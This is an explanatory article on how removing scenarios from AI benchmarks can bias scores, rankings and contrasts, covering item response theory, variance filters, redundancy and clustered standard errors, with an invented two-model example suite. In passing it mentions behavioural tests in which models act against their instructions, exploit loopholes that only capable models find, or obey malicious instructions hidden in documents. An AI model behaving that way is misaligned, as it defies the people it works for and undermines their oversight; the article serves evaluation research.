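# Removing scenarios from AI benchmarks without biasing the results

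## What a benchmark score estimates and how removal can change it

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring what a model does in each. A test case can be an exam question, a coding task, or a simulated situation in which a model has tools and some opportunity to misuse them. *Scenario* is the general word for all of these; in psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with designing tests, the term is *item*. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as how many coding tasks a model completes, while others measure behaviour, such as how often a model acts against its instructions. In both cases, the headline figure is usually an average over scenarios, and the benchmark's maintainers may later want to remove some of them.

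Evaluators can have three reasons for removing a scenario. A scenario has *low informativeness* if its result hardly changes what an evaluator believes about the quantity of interest. It is *redundant* if the results of the remaining scenarios already predict its result. It is *defective* if its result does not reflect what its author wrote it to test, for example because the scoring is wrong.

People often look for such scenarios to save money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that covering nine benchmarks with a single run per configuration cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, roughly $40,000. Another reason is that benchmarks saturate as models improve. The best models get nearly everything right, and the share of scenarios that still separate models shrinks, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes. *Benchmark-Based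 Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a long-used multiple-choice exam, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score (though a developer can also leave a score out for strategic reasons). A third reason is that benchmarks contain errors. Ndzomga cites a 2025 count in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for incorrect work.

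These motives lead to different goals. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, distinguishes *compression*, which is meant to reproduce the full benchmark's result with fewer scenarios, from *repair*, which researchers undertake when they suspect that the full result should not be reproduced. A changed score counts as a failure in compression but may be the purpose of a repair.

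### The response matrix and the score

The *response matrix* is a table of results from running several models on the same benchmark, with one row per model and one column per scenario. A cell is 1 if the model solved the task (or misbehaved, in a behavioural test) and 0 if it did not. If each model attempts a scenario several times, the cell holds the fraction of attempts that succeeded. For example, agents attempt each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times, so a cell can be 0.4.

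A model's score is a weighted average of the cells in its row, with weights that sum to one. Most benchmarks weight all scenarios equally. The main score in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, is the unweighted mean over 615 questions. But weights can also be unequal, as in one of the estimators in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which keeps a few questions to represent groups and gives each one the weight of its whole group.

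Removing scenarios from an equally weighted benchmark changes the weights in the average. In a set of 100, each scenario has a weight of 1%. Removing 40 of them reduces their weights to zero and raises the weight of each of the remaining 60 to about 1.67%. The models' behavior is the same, but the average now covers a different mix of situations.

Whether that matters depends on what the average is taken to describe. It can be read as describing only these scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes a more ambitious reading, which treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and the score as an estimate, with a standard error, of the model's mean over that population. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language education, treats its own 1,000 tasks this way. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) insists, this reading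 needs assumptions that connect the sample to the population. Ndzomga doubts that they hold, because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample of whatever their authors could assemble.

The doubt is more serious for behavioural tests. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model might act against its instructions, so a misbehaviour rate of 30% means the model misbehaved in 30% of the situations somebody chose to write. A designer who changes the mix of situations also changes what the rate measures, even if the new mix is better.

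### Level, ranking and contrast

A benchmark score can serve several purposes, and removing scenarios can make it unreliable for one purpose without harming it for another. The *target quantity* is what the evaluator wants the score to estimate. It can be a *level* (the rate at which a model solves tasks or misbehaves), a *ranking* (the order of several models), or a *contrast* (the effect of changing one factor, such as a prompt or a round of training, while holding everything else fixed).

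A small invented case makes the differences easy to see. Nobody ran these models, and the numbers are round so that a reader can redo the arithmetic. The example suite has 100 scenarios and two models, A and B:

- 40 quiet scenarios, in which neither model misbehaves;
- 20 near-copies of a single scenario, in which A misbehaves every time and B never does;
- 40 varied scenarios, in which A misbehaves in 10 and B in 20.

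A therefore misbehaves in 30 of 100 scenarios and B in 20. Their levels are 30% and 20%, and B ranks as better behaved. If B is A after an extra round of safety training, the 10-point gap is a contrast, the measured effect of that training.

In the full suite, all of A's disadvantage comes from the near-copies, which give one situation a fifth of the total weight. Whether that situation deserves so much weight depends on how much it matters outside the test, which can't be determined from the response matrix. The full score is a reference point for measuring what a removal changes, but it isn't necessarily correct.

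### The arithmetic of a removal

Let M be a model's mean over the full benchmark. A designer drops a fraction f of the scenarios; call the model's mean on the dropped ones D and its mean on the kept ones K. With equal weights, the full mean is a blend of the two parts:

M = (1 − f)K + fD

Solve for K, subtract M, and the result is

K − M = f(M − D)/(1 − f)

Whatever the reason for removing scenarios, the mean score on the kept scenarios equals the full mean only if the dropped scenarios have the same mean as the full set. Dropping scenarios with a lower mean raises the model's score, and dropping scenarios with a higher mean lowers it. If the way someone chose which scenarios to keep systematically shifts the score, that shift is *selection bias*.

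The factor f/(1 − f) grows faster as f increases. At 10% removal it is 0.11, so even a large difference between the dropped mean D and the full mean M hardly changes the score. At 40% it is 0.67. At 90% it is 9, so a two-point difference between D and M moves the score by 18 points.

The identity can also be used to infer, from a published change in score, how models did on the removed tasks relative to the rest. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took five benchmarks with public per-task scores, deleted the tasks that an audit had flagged as faulty, and found that the average model score rose on all five. Models had therefore done worse, on average, on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Broken scoring that rejects good work would have that effect, but so would tasks that are merely hard, and the rise alone doesn't show which of these the audit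 had flagged.

For a contrast between models A and B, the same formula applies to differences, so the estimate is the average of A's cell minus B's across all columns. Miller recommends such paired differences when two models answer the same questions, because they usually cancel some of the noise. Removing scenarios leaves the contrast unchanged if the mean difference on the dropped scenarios equals the mean difference overall. This condition is weaker than the one for levels, because both models' scores can change as long as they change by the same amount.

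The example suite shows how much the targets can differ. The batches in this table are contrived, and no sensible removal rule (the stated criterion and threshold for dropping scenarios) would pick them.

| Scenarios dropped | A's rate | B's rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| 10: 4 quiet, 2 near-copies, 4 varied (A misbehaves in 1, B in 2) | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
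| 20: 18 quiet, 2 near-copies | 35% | 25% | +10 points |
| 40: 28 quiet, 12 near-copies | 30% | 33.3% | −3.3 points |

Dropping ten scenarios in proportion changes none of the results. Dropping 18 quiet scenarios and two near-copies raises both levels by five points but doesn't change the ranking or the contrast. The results still show whether the training worked, but the misbehaviour rates are now wrong.

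Removing the 40 scenarios is worse. A misbehaves in 12 of them, or 30%, which matches its overall rate, so its score does not change. An evaluator who tested the pruning on A alone would therefore see no problem. But B misbehaves in none of the 40, so its rate rises by 13.3 points and the ranking of the two models reverses.

A's steady 30% also hides two changes that offset each other. The varied scenarios, on which A does better than its average, have gone from 40% of the weight to two thirds, which pulls A's rate down, and the loss of quiet scenarios pushes it back up. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) warns of the same cancellation in capability benchmarks. A subset that overrepresents some abilities and underrepresents others can reproduce the overall score almost perfectly while misestimating every ability. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that a removal was harmless.

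### Why rankings often survive when levels do not

Real removals seem to resemble the removal of 20 more often than the removal of 40. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a fixed subset of 40 tasks for users who want a cheaper check. The subset ranks the 24 entries in the paper's results in nearly the same order as the full set does. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.95, which means that, with no ties, about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs of entries are in the same order. The scores changed by 2.3 points on average, and in one case by 9.8.

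Ndzomga found a larger gap between predicting rankings and predicting scores on eight agent benchmarks. He tested the best selection method for each benchmark in five ways, using agents held out from the selection. The rank correlation between reduced and full results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but R², which measures how well the subset predicts the scores themselves, fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. He advises benchmark operators to report rankings from a reduced suite and not its raw scores.

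The pattern has a mechanical cause. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, study subsets drawn at random. They define each model's error as its subset mean minus its full mean, the same K − M as above, and call the average of these errors across models the *common shift*. The common shift is positive when the subset is easier than the full set. It averages out to zero over many random draws, but any single draw has one.

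Testing more models does not remove the shift either. Under their simplifying assumption that all pairs of models are equally correlated, the typical size of the shift is proportional to √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), where m is the number of models and ρ is how much the models succeed and fail on the same scenarios. As m grows, the second term vanishes and √ρ remains. Models that share architectures and training data have a sizeable ρ, so an easy subset is easy for nearly all of them, and their scores rise together without changing their order.

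Stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order of models intact, so Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer. But this argument assumes that the distortion is roughly the same for every model. Scenarios that models fail for different reasons break that assumption, as the near-copies in the example suite do.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed question pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, when surface features of the wording gave the answer away, and kept 476 of 790. For 14 models, the rank correlation with the full set was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. This difference could be due to chance, since 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation. The changed order might even be correct, since some models may be better than others at exploiting the cues. The survey by Ling and colleagues adds that a subset can preserve the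 overall ranking but still reverse the order of models with close scores. Buyers and regulators are often trying to tell such models apart.

### What a published average leaves out

Suppose the designer of the example suite reports only that 60 of 100 scenarios were kept, and that A misbehaved in 30% of those and B in 33.3%. The identity is then one equation with two unknowns, M and D. A's full rate could be anything from 18% (if A misbehaved in none of the dropped scenarios) to 58% (if it misbehaved in all of them). B's could be anything from 20% to 60%, so the reader cannot tell which had the higher full rate.

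Publishing the full averages next to the reduced ones would let readers calculate D by subtraction. They would still need the response matrix to try a slightly different threshold, check whether the result depends on a handful of scenarios, or compute a standard error for the paired difference.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that every benchmark run already produces a result for each scenario, but evaluators routinely discard these results once they have the average. In its most telling example, researchers took 1,000 short deduction puzzles about which animal is afraid of which, from an older benchmark called bAbI, and grouped them by how models performed on them. The groups followed the correct answers, with the "sheep" puzzles in one group and nearly all the "wolf" puzzles in another. The models apparently differed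 partly in how they leaned towards particular animals, which had little to do with deduction and can't be seen in an average over the 1,000 puzzles.

To show that release is practical, the same researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset, and 11 is a small number of models from which to judge an item.

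Making scenarios public risks contamination, because developers may train on them, by accident or otherwise. The position paper argues that releases can be staged, restricted to verified users, or combined with a hidden set, and that knowing which items exist also helps developers filter them out of training data. It also addresses the complaint about extra work, arguing that nobody has to rerun a model because the responses already exist.

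Designers can let readers check a removal with less risk of contamination than it might seem, because the identity uses only outcomes. A designer could publish the matrix with anonymous column labels and keep every scenario secret. Readers would need the text only to judge whether a scenario was defective or a copy of another. Ndzomga asks for something close to this minimum, a single flat file with one row for each pair of agent and task. Readers can use such a file to check a removal only if it includes outcomes for the scenarios the designer dropped.

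## Removing scenarios that tell little

The 40 quiet scenarios are the obvious first candidates for removal from the example suite. Neither model misbehaves in any of them, and they use 40% of the testing budget. They don't help an evaluator tell which model behaves better, but they do count toward how often each model misbehaves, so removing them would inflate both models' rates.

How informative a scenario is therefore depends on the target quantity. It also depends on the *reference models*, the models whose results an evaluator uses to decide which scenarios to keep. A scenario that A and B both handle well might separate two weaker models, or a future model might fail it.

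### Variance, discrimination and information

The simplest measure is the variance of a scenario's column in the response matrix. If a share p of the reference models gets a 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the models split evenly and zero when they all agree. A scenario is at the *ceiling* if every model succeeds and at the *floor* if every model fails. A benchmark with many such scenarios can hide large differences between models. For example, Claude Opus and Qwen Plus score 91.3% and 90.4% on the science exam GPQA but are over 20% apart on the harder SuperGPQA (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*).

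Many filters set a threshold on this variance or on p. Ndzomga keeps only agent tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) discards questions if their mean accuracy is above 95% or the standard deviation of their results is below 1%. For right-or-wrong answers, the second condition removes a hard question only if fewer than about one model in 10,000 solves it. The filter therefore removes far more easy questions than hard ones.

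A scenario's variance reflects any disagreement between models, including noise. *Discrimination* is the extent to which models that do well on a scenario also do well overall. It can be estimated by correlating models' scores on the scenario with their total scores. The correlation is negative when weaker models do better than stronger ones, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) excludes such items as effectively uninformative. Excluding them is often sensible in an exam, where a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern, but it is riskier in a behavioural test. If only capable models can find a loophole, the scenario that contains it will have negative discrimination, and excluding it hides a problem that grows with capability.

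*Item response theory*, a framework from psychometrics, combines difficulty and discrimination in one formula. In its two-parameter version, a model with ability θ succeeds on a scenario with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here b is the scenario's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. The simpler *Rasch model* gives every scenario the same a. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the response matrix.

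*Fisher information* measures how much one result narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across scenarios, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success, a = 1.5 | Information, a = 1.5 | Information, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
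| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 | 0.003 |

With a = 1.5, a scenario has an information of 0.56 when ability equals difficulty and 0.024 when they lie three units apart, so it takes 23 badly matched scenarios to provide as much information as one well-matched scenario. As the last column shows, a scenario with higher discrimination (a = 2.5) is nearly three times as informative as one with a = 1.5 when ability equals difficulty, but less informative when they lie two units apart.

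This explains an odd result in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a related four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks and selected the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination. Scores on these items varied widely when the comparison included four deliberately weak models. Without those four, the variance was zero to four decimal places. The items separated weak models from strong ones very well but could not separate the strong ones from each other. A designer who had used all 12 as reference models would have kept the wrong items for comparing the strong models.

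### Scenarios that later models may need

The best current model would solve a scenario with a = 1.5 and a difficulty three units above the model's ability about once in 100 attempts, so most filters based on current results would drop the scenario. A later model that is three units more able would solve it about half the time. The scenario's information would then rise from 0.024 to 0.56, which may make it one of the most useful in the suite.

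A scenario three units below the best model's ability has the same Fisher information at that ability, 0.024, as one three units above it, but the easier one will become useful again only if someone tests weaker models. A designer who wants to keep room for progress therefore has to look at the difficulty b as well. The same holds for the headroom score that Zhou and colleagues calculate, which is the slope of an item's success curve at the best model's ability. That slope is as flat for items far above the model's ability as for items far below it.

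*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks for AI agents, has room to measure stronger agents. Every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and a Rasch model fitted to the results puts the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability. The paper's plot keeps the tasks that every agent always solved or that no agent solved, and marks them with hollow circles. The data put no upper limit on the difficulty of a task that no agent has solved, so such a task could be slightly out of reach or impossible.

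Older benchmarks are often too easy for the best models. In the 11 that Zhou and colleagues examined, item difficulty rarely exceeds 1.0, while the best models have abilities above 3.0. Deleting the few hard items would remove most of the room these models still have to improve their scores.

Wang and colleagues ran nine reference models 40 times on each item and kept an item only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. They argue that removing the other items would not change the results for models within the reference models' range of ability, but they acknowledge that future models may fall outside that range.

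In behavioural tests, this rule can discard important results even for the measured models. It drops an item that eight models always pass and one always fails, because the item's difficulty can't be estimated precisely. But an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour would want to know about the model that fails every time. In the example suite, A misbehaves in every near-copy and B in none. If this held over repeated attempts, the rule would remove the near-copies along with the quiet scenarios. On the remaining 40 varied scenarios, A misbehaves in 25% and B in 50%, so the ranking reverses.

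### Dropping the quiet scenarios

Removing only the 40 quiet scenarios distorts the comparison less. A now misbehaves in 30 of 60 scenarios and B in 20 of 60, so their rates rise from 30% and 20% to 50% and 33%. Their order stays the same, as it must whenever all the models have the same mean on the dropped scenarios, because the removal then only shifts and stretches the scale. Here that mean is zero, so the removal multiplies every rate, and every difference between rates, by 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67.

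The gap between A and B therefore grows from 10 points to almost 17, but the evidence for it is no stronger. If A and B never misbehave in the same varied scenario, and the scenarios are treated as independent draws, the standard error of the paired difference is 7.0 points in the full suite and 11.6 in the pruned one, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors in both. The evaluator runs 40% fewer scenarios and loses almost no information about the ranking. But if B is A after safety training, a reader of the pruned result will think the training achieved more than the full suite shows.

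Removing the 40 quiet scenarios raises the average misbehaviour rate, because their zeros were part of it. Those zeros are also evidence of good behaviour. If the 40 scenarios are a random draw from situations of their kind, 40 zeros put a 95% upper bound of about 7% on a model's misbehaviour rate in those situations. A reader who sees only "50%" doesn't learn that A appears to be safe in a large class of situations.

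The guarantee about order also doesn't cover models that nobody had tested when the designer chose the scenarios. A third model, C, might misbehave in 25 of the quiet scenarios and 10 of the varied ones. It would then have the worst rate of the three models on the full suite (35%) but the best on the pruned suite (10 in 60, or 17%).

### A filter on safety benchmarks

Uninformative scenarios are common in safety benchmarks because many current models refuse nearly all harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied six safety benchmarks of 100 to 11,435 prompts each, with results from 29 to 82 models. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts.

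Before choosing a fixed subset, they discarded every prompt whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With 82 models, the variance is 0.012 if one model differs from the rest, so the rule removes only prompts on which all the models agree. In a study with 99 or more models, the same threshold would also remove prompts on which exactly one model is unsafe.

They built subsets from the remaining prompts by several methods, one of which repeatedly adds the prompt that most reduces the standard errors of the ability estimates. They then measured how closely each subset's ranking of ten held-out models matched the full benchmark's, averaging over 70 to 100 random splits. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 adversarial prompts, the standard-error method reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with 99.8% fewer prompts. On HarmBench, another of the six benchmarks, random subsets did about as well as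 chosen ones.

Spagliardi and colleagues judge success by ranking, and removing unanimous prompts is harmless for ranking the models they measured, as explained above. But it would distort estimates of how often a model is unsafe. Suppose half of the 1,000 Anthropic Red Team prompts were unanimously safe. Deleting them would double every model's unsafe rate, so a rate of 4.3% would become 8.6%.

They also point out that fitted ability separates models whose raw scores are all near the ceiling. Two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart in ability. That distance depends on very few results, since on 1,000 prompts the first model would give about 43 unsafe responses and the second would give one. Ability estimates are also least precise at the top of the scale, because P(1 − P) shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1.

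A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that safety may not be a single trait. A model can refuse direct harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. If most of a benchmark consists of direct requests, the few scenarios about hidden instructions will separate models poorly on the main scale, and a filter that removes them also removes the only measurement of whether models obey such instructions. Katupputhur Ramprasath found a similar pattern in BBQ, a test of social bias, in the Stanford course project *How Many Items Do You Really Need?* The most informative 5% of the questions in an MMLU sample ranked models almost as the whole sample did, with a correlation of 0.96, but on BBQ even the most informative 20% reached only 0.63. The project's explanation is that BBQ's questions about age, gender, race and so on measure different things.

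### Scenarios that are flat across models but respond to a change

Variance across models is also a poor guide to which scenarios are needed to measure contrasts, such as the effect of changing a prompt. In the example suite, the 40 quiet scenarios don't help to compare A with B. Suppose an evaluator adds a line to every prompt saying that the task is urgent, and both models then misbehave in 12 of the quiet scenarios and behave as before everywhere else. Urgency raises both misbehaviour rates by 12 points in the full suite, but a suite without the quiet scenarios would show no effect.

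*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a study of optimism in language models, has real data of this kind. It asked 16 models to estimate, on a scale of 0 to 100, the probability that something would go well and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100, and the amount by which they exceed 100, called *Skew*, measures optimism. In the 60 main scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, 14 models were optimistic and two were pessimistic.

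The benchmark also has 15 control items that give the probability in the text, for example that 25% of applicants are accepted. All the models repeated the given figure, so their Skew was zero. A filter on variance across models would delete all 15 items, but one of the study's better findings depends on comparing them with the main scenarios. The comparison shows that models are biased when they have to estimate a probability but not when they can read it in the text.

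Another of their experiments added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to the scenarios. The two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Results on a scenario where all models agreed before the change could well shift as much as on any other.

### What the filter in OptimismBench does to its claims

Cho and Koshiyama applied a variance filter to the main scenarios. While building the set, they replaced scenarios whose standard deviation across models was below 3 as not ambiguous enough. They don't say how many they replaced. Agreement between models is an imperfect sign that a question has an obvious answer. If every model gives a small business a 60% chance of success, the outcome is still uncertain, but the scenario fails the filter.

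The filter affects each of the study's claims differently. The direction of its effect on average optimism is unknown. The final set exaggerates the models' optimism if they shared a Skew of zero on the replaced scenarios, and understates their optimism if they were all equally and strongly optimistic there.

The filter casts the most doubt on the claim that the bias is "primarily a model property". That claim rests on an analysis in which the model accounts for 35.3% of the variance in Skew, the scenario for 24.2%, and the subject area for 3.7%, with 36.8% unexplained. (A second version in the paper's appendix gives the model 38.6%.) But the filter selected scenarios because models differ on them, so it tends to raise the model's share, and the remaining scenarios can't provide a neutral test of how much models differ. If 12 of the original 60 scenarios had been completely flat, with every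 model showing the average Skew, and the other 48 had resembled the final set, the model's share in the original set would have been about 28%. It would have been lower still if the flat scenarios had differed from the average, since that would have increased the scenario's share. The number 12 is hypothetical, and the model might still have been the largest named factor in the original set.

The same concern applies to the comparison of languages. Average Skew has a standard deviation of 7.2 points across models and only 1.5 across languages, but the filter selected for scenarios that separate models and not for scenarios that separate languages.

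Their finding about training is more reliable. They compared base models with versions trained further for chat, and Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The filter may have changed the size of these shifts, but it could have created their direction only by replacing scenarios on which the training had a large effect in the opposite direction.

Cho and Koshiyama checked the effect of a different exclusion. They left out responses of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals to commit, and reported that including them changes Skew by at most 1.3 points and does not reverse any model's direction. Checking the variance filter the same way would require the results for the replaced scenarios.

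### When such filters are justified

The main argument for removing uninformative scenarios is cost. Ndzomga reports a median cost of roughly $800 in API fees to run one agent on his selection of benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and a scenario that every plausible model will pass is a poor use of that money. The other argument is that a designer who retires saturated scenarios can spend the savings on harder ones, which may separate models again. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, uses fitted difficulty and discrimination to decide on an ongoing basis which items to retire.

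Both arguments are good if the evaluator wants a ranking and the new models are similar enough to the reference models that the dropped scenarios would still not separate them. They do not justify reporting the new average as a measure of absolute performance. Ndzomga's filter, for example, forces the reference agents' average on the kept tasks to lie between 30% and 70%, however easy or hard the original benchmark was. The filter can also leave too few tasks. SciCode, a coding benchmark, had only four in that range, so he left it out of the main evaluation.

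An evaluator can sometimes save money by removing scenarios and still estimate a model's overall level of performance. One way is to use item response theory, which accounts for which scenarios the model attempted. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports simulations in which test-takers answered only part of a question bank. The raw share of correct answers differed from the score on the whole bank by 0.24, while estimates from an item response model differed by 0.10. However, the simulated answers came from a two-parameter model, a favourable condition that real benchmarks may not meet.

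A simpler way to handle quiet scenarios is to skip the runs but keep the scenarios in the denominator. An evaluator who is confident that a later version of A would also behave well in the 40 quiet scenarios can enter 40 zeros and divide by 100. If the new version misbehaves in 30 of the other 60, the reported rate is 30% rather than 50%. The zeros are an assumption, but the evaluator can state it and run a few of the skipped scenarios each time to test it.

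That assumption is safer for capability than for behaviour. Models generally become more capable, so a task that every good model solves today will probably remain solved. Misbehaviour does not reliably rise or fall from one model to the next. A new model may misbehave where its predecessors did not because it is capable enough to notice an opportunity, or because its developer changed the training. A scenario may also have looked quiet only by luck. Ndzomga recommends full runs when setting up a benchmark, when monitoring for drift and after major jumps in capability. For a behavioural benchmark, a change in how the developer trains the model is an equally good reason to rerun the quiet scenarios.

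## Removing scenarios that repeat others

Model A misbehaves in all 20 near-copies in the example suite and model B in none, so running any one of them shows a lot about how the two models differ. After running one, an evaluator can predict the results of the other 19, which makes them redundant.

Redundancy differs from low informativeness because it depends on which other scenarios are in the set. A quiet scenario provides little information about A and B even when run alone, whereas a near-copy provides a lot until a second copy is added. Each of the 20 copies is predictable from the other 19, so a designer who deletes every predictable scenario at once loses all 20. The designer can keep one by deleting them one at a time and rechecking which are still predictable after each deletion.

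In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) found a clear case of redundancy among whole benchmarks. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of the spatial and visual skills that robots need. Where2Place, which asks a model to point to a location in an image, spreads the models' scores more widely than any other test except RefSpatial-Bench, which also involves pointing. Their selection procedure rates each benchmark by multiplying its spread by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen can't explain. It picked RefSpatial-Bench first and then passed over Where2Place three times.

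They also predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11, testing the predictions on models left out of the fit. The predictions explained 73% of the variance in Where2Place scores but only 32% in RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs. They acknowledge that a benchmark can be hard to predict because it measures something distinct or because its scores are noisy.

### Similar text, similar results and shared ability

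Designers can look for repeats in the wording of scenarios, in models' results on them, or in the part of those results that the models' overall ability does not explain. These methods often identify different scenarios as repeats.

Comparing the texts of scenarios takes little computation and no model runs, but comparing their results requires many models. With only A and B, a column of the response matrix has four possible forms, so unrelated scenarios will often match. If A and B never misbehave in the same varied scenario, the ten varied scenarios in which A misbehaves have the same column as the near-copies. A rule that deleted every duplicate column would cut the suite from 100 scenarios to three.

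With many models, the difficulty is that almost everything correlates. Strong models do well on most questions and weak models do badly, so a history question and an algebra question can have similar columns without repeating each other. The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic for this problem in 1984, known as *Q3*. The analyst fits an item response model, subtracts the predicted chance of success from each actual result, and correlates what is left for two scenarios j and k across all models:

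Q3 = corr(x_j − P_j, x_k − P_k)

Here x is a model's result and P is its predicted chance of success. If overall ability explains everything two scenarios have in common, Q3 is close to zero. Near-copies still have a high Q3, because a strong model that unexpectedly fails one usually fails the others too.

Navasardyan and Davtyan applied a similar method to whole benchmarks. They estimated general capability from nine tests that have little to do with space or robots, removed its influence from the scores on each of the 12 physical benchmarks, and correlated the remainders with one another.

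| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | After removing general capability |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.00 | −0.36 |

Across all pairs, the average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The first two pairs remain close substitutes. ERQA and EmbSpatial looked fairly similar mainly because good models do well on both. A designer could still drop one of the two and rank models by general capability, but would lose a separate measurement of what each model is good at.

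### What 20 copies are worth

Redundant scenarios make a result look more precise than it is. If n scenarios form a group in which any two results have correlation ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scenarios. This is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0, 20 scenarios count as 20, and with ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.9. With ρ = 0.9, which is realistic for near-copies, they count as 1.1. Writing more copies barely helps, since the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ.

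The denominator is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes confidence intervals about 22.5% wider. When groups differ in size, using the average size gives a reasonable approximation.

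Benchmarks generated from templates can have very large design effects. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. They estimate that the questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. With an average of 57 questions per rule, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.9. The best model scored about 74%, and the standard error for a score near that would be about half a percentage point with 6,690 independent questions but almost four points with 130. The top three models are within one point of each other, and tests that treat the rule as the unit of analysis can't distinguish them.

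Copies also weaken claims of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 approximately independent prompts for a model that produces harmful output 1% of the time to have less than a 5% chance of producing none. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, which exceeds that number, but if they consisted of 104 families of five paraphrases with ρ = 0.5 (an invented structure), the effective size would be only 173.

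The same data can have different effective sizes because ρ depends on the quantity an analyst estimates. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

Here too, estimating an overall rate differs from comparing models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. For estimating the overall rate of naming, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers. *Who Gets Named* argues that reducing the sample size this way would be a correction in the wrong direction when comparing models. All four models answered the same prompts, so a prompt that tends to produce names raises every model's rate, and its effect cancels out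 of the comparison.

The near-copies in the example suite repeat the same difference between A and B 20 times, so nothing cancels. When an evaluator compares two models, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the models' differences on scenarios in the same group, and here it is at its maximum.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can keep all the copies and correct the stated uncertainty. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for this. They start from the ordinary standard error and add a term for scenarios that belong to the same group:

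SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different scenarios i and j in the same group, s is a scenario's score, and s̄ is the overall mean. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes.

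Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. The standard error grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%. A model's scores on two questions about the same passage may therefore be only weakly related, and a designer who kept one question per passage would delete most of RACE-H while removing very little repetition.

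Treating the 20 near-copies as one group raises the standard error of the difference between A and B from 7.0 points to 18.9. The 10-point gap is then about half a standard error, so the suite gives almost no evidence about which model behaves better in general.

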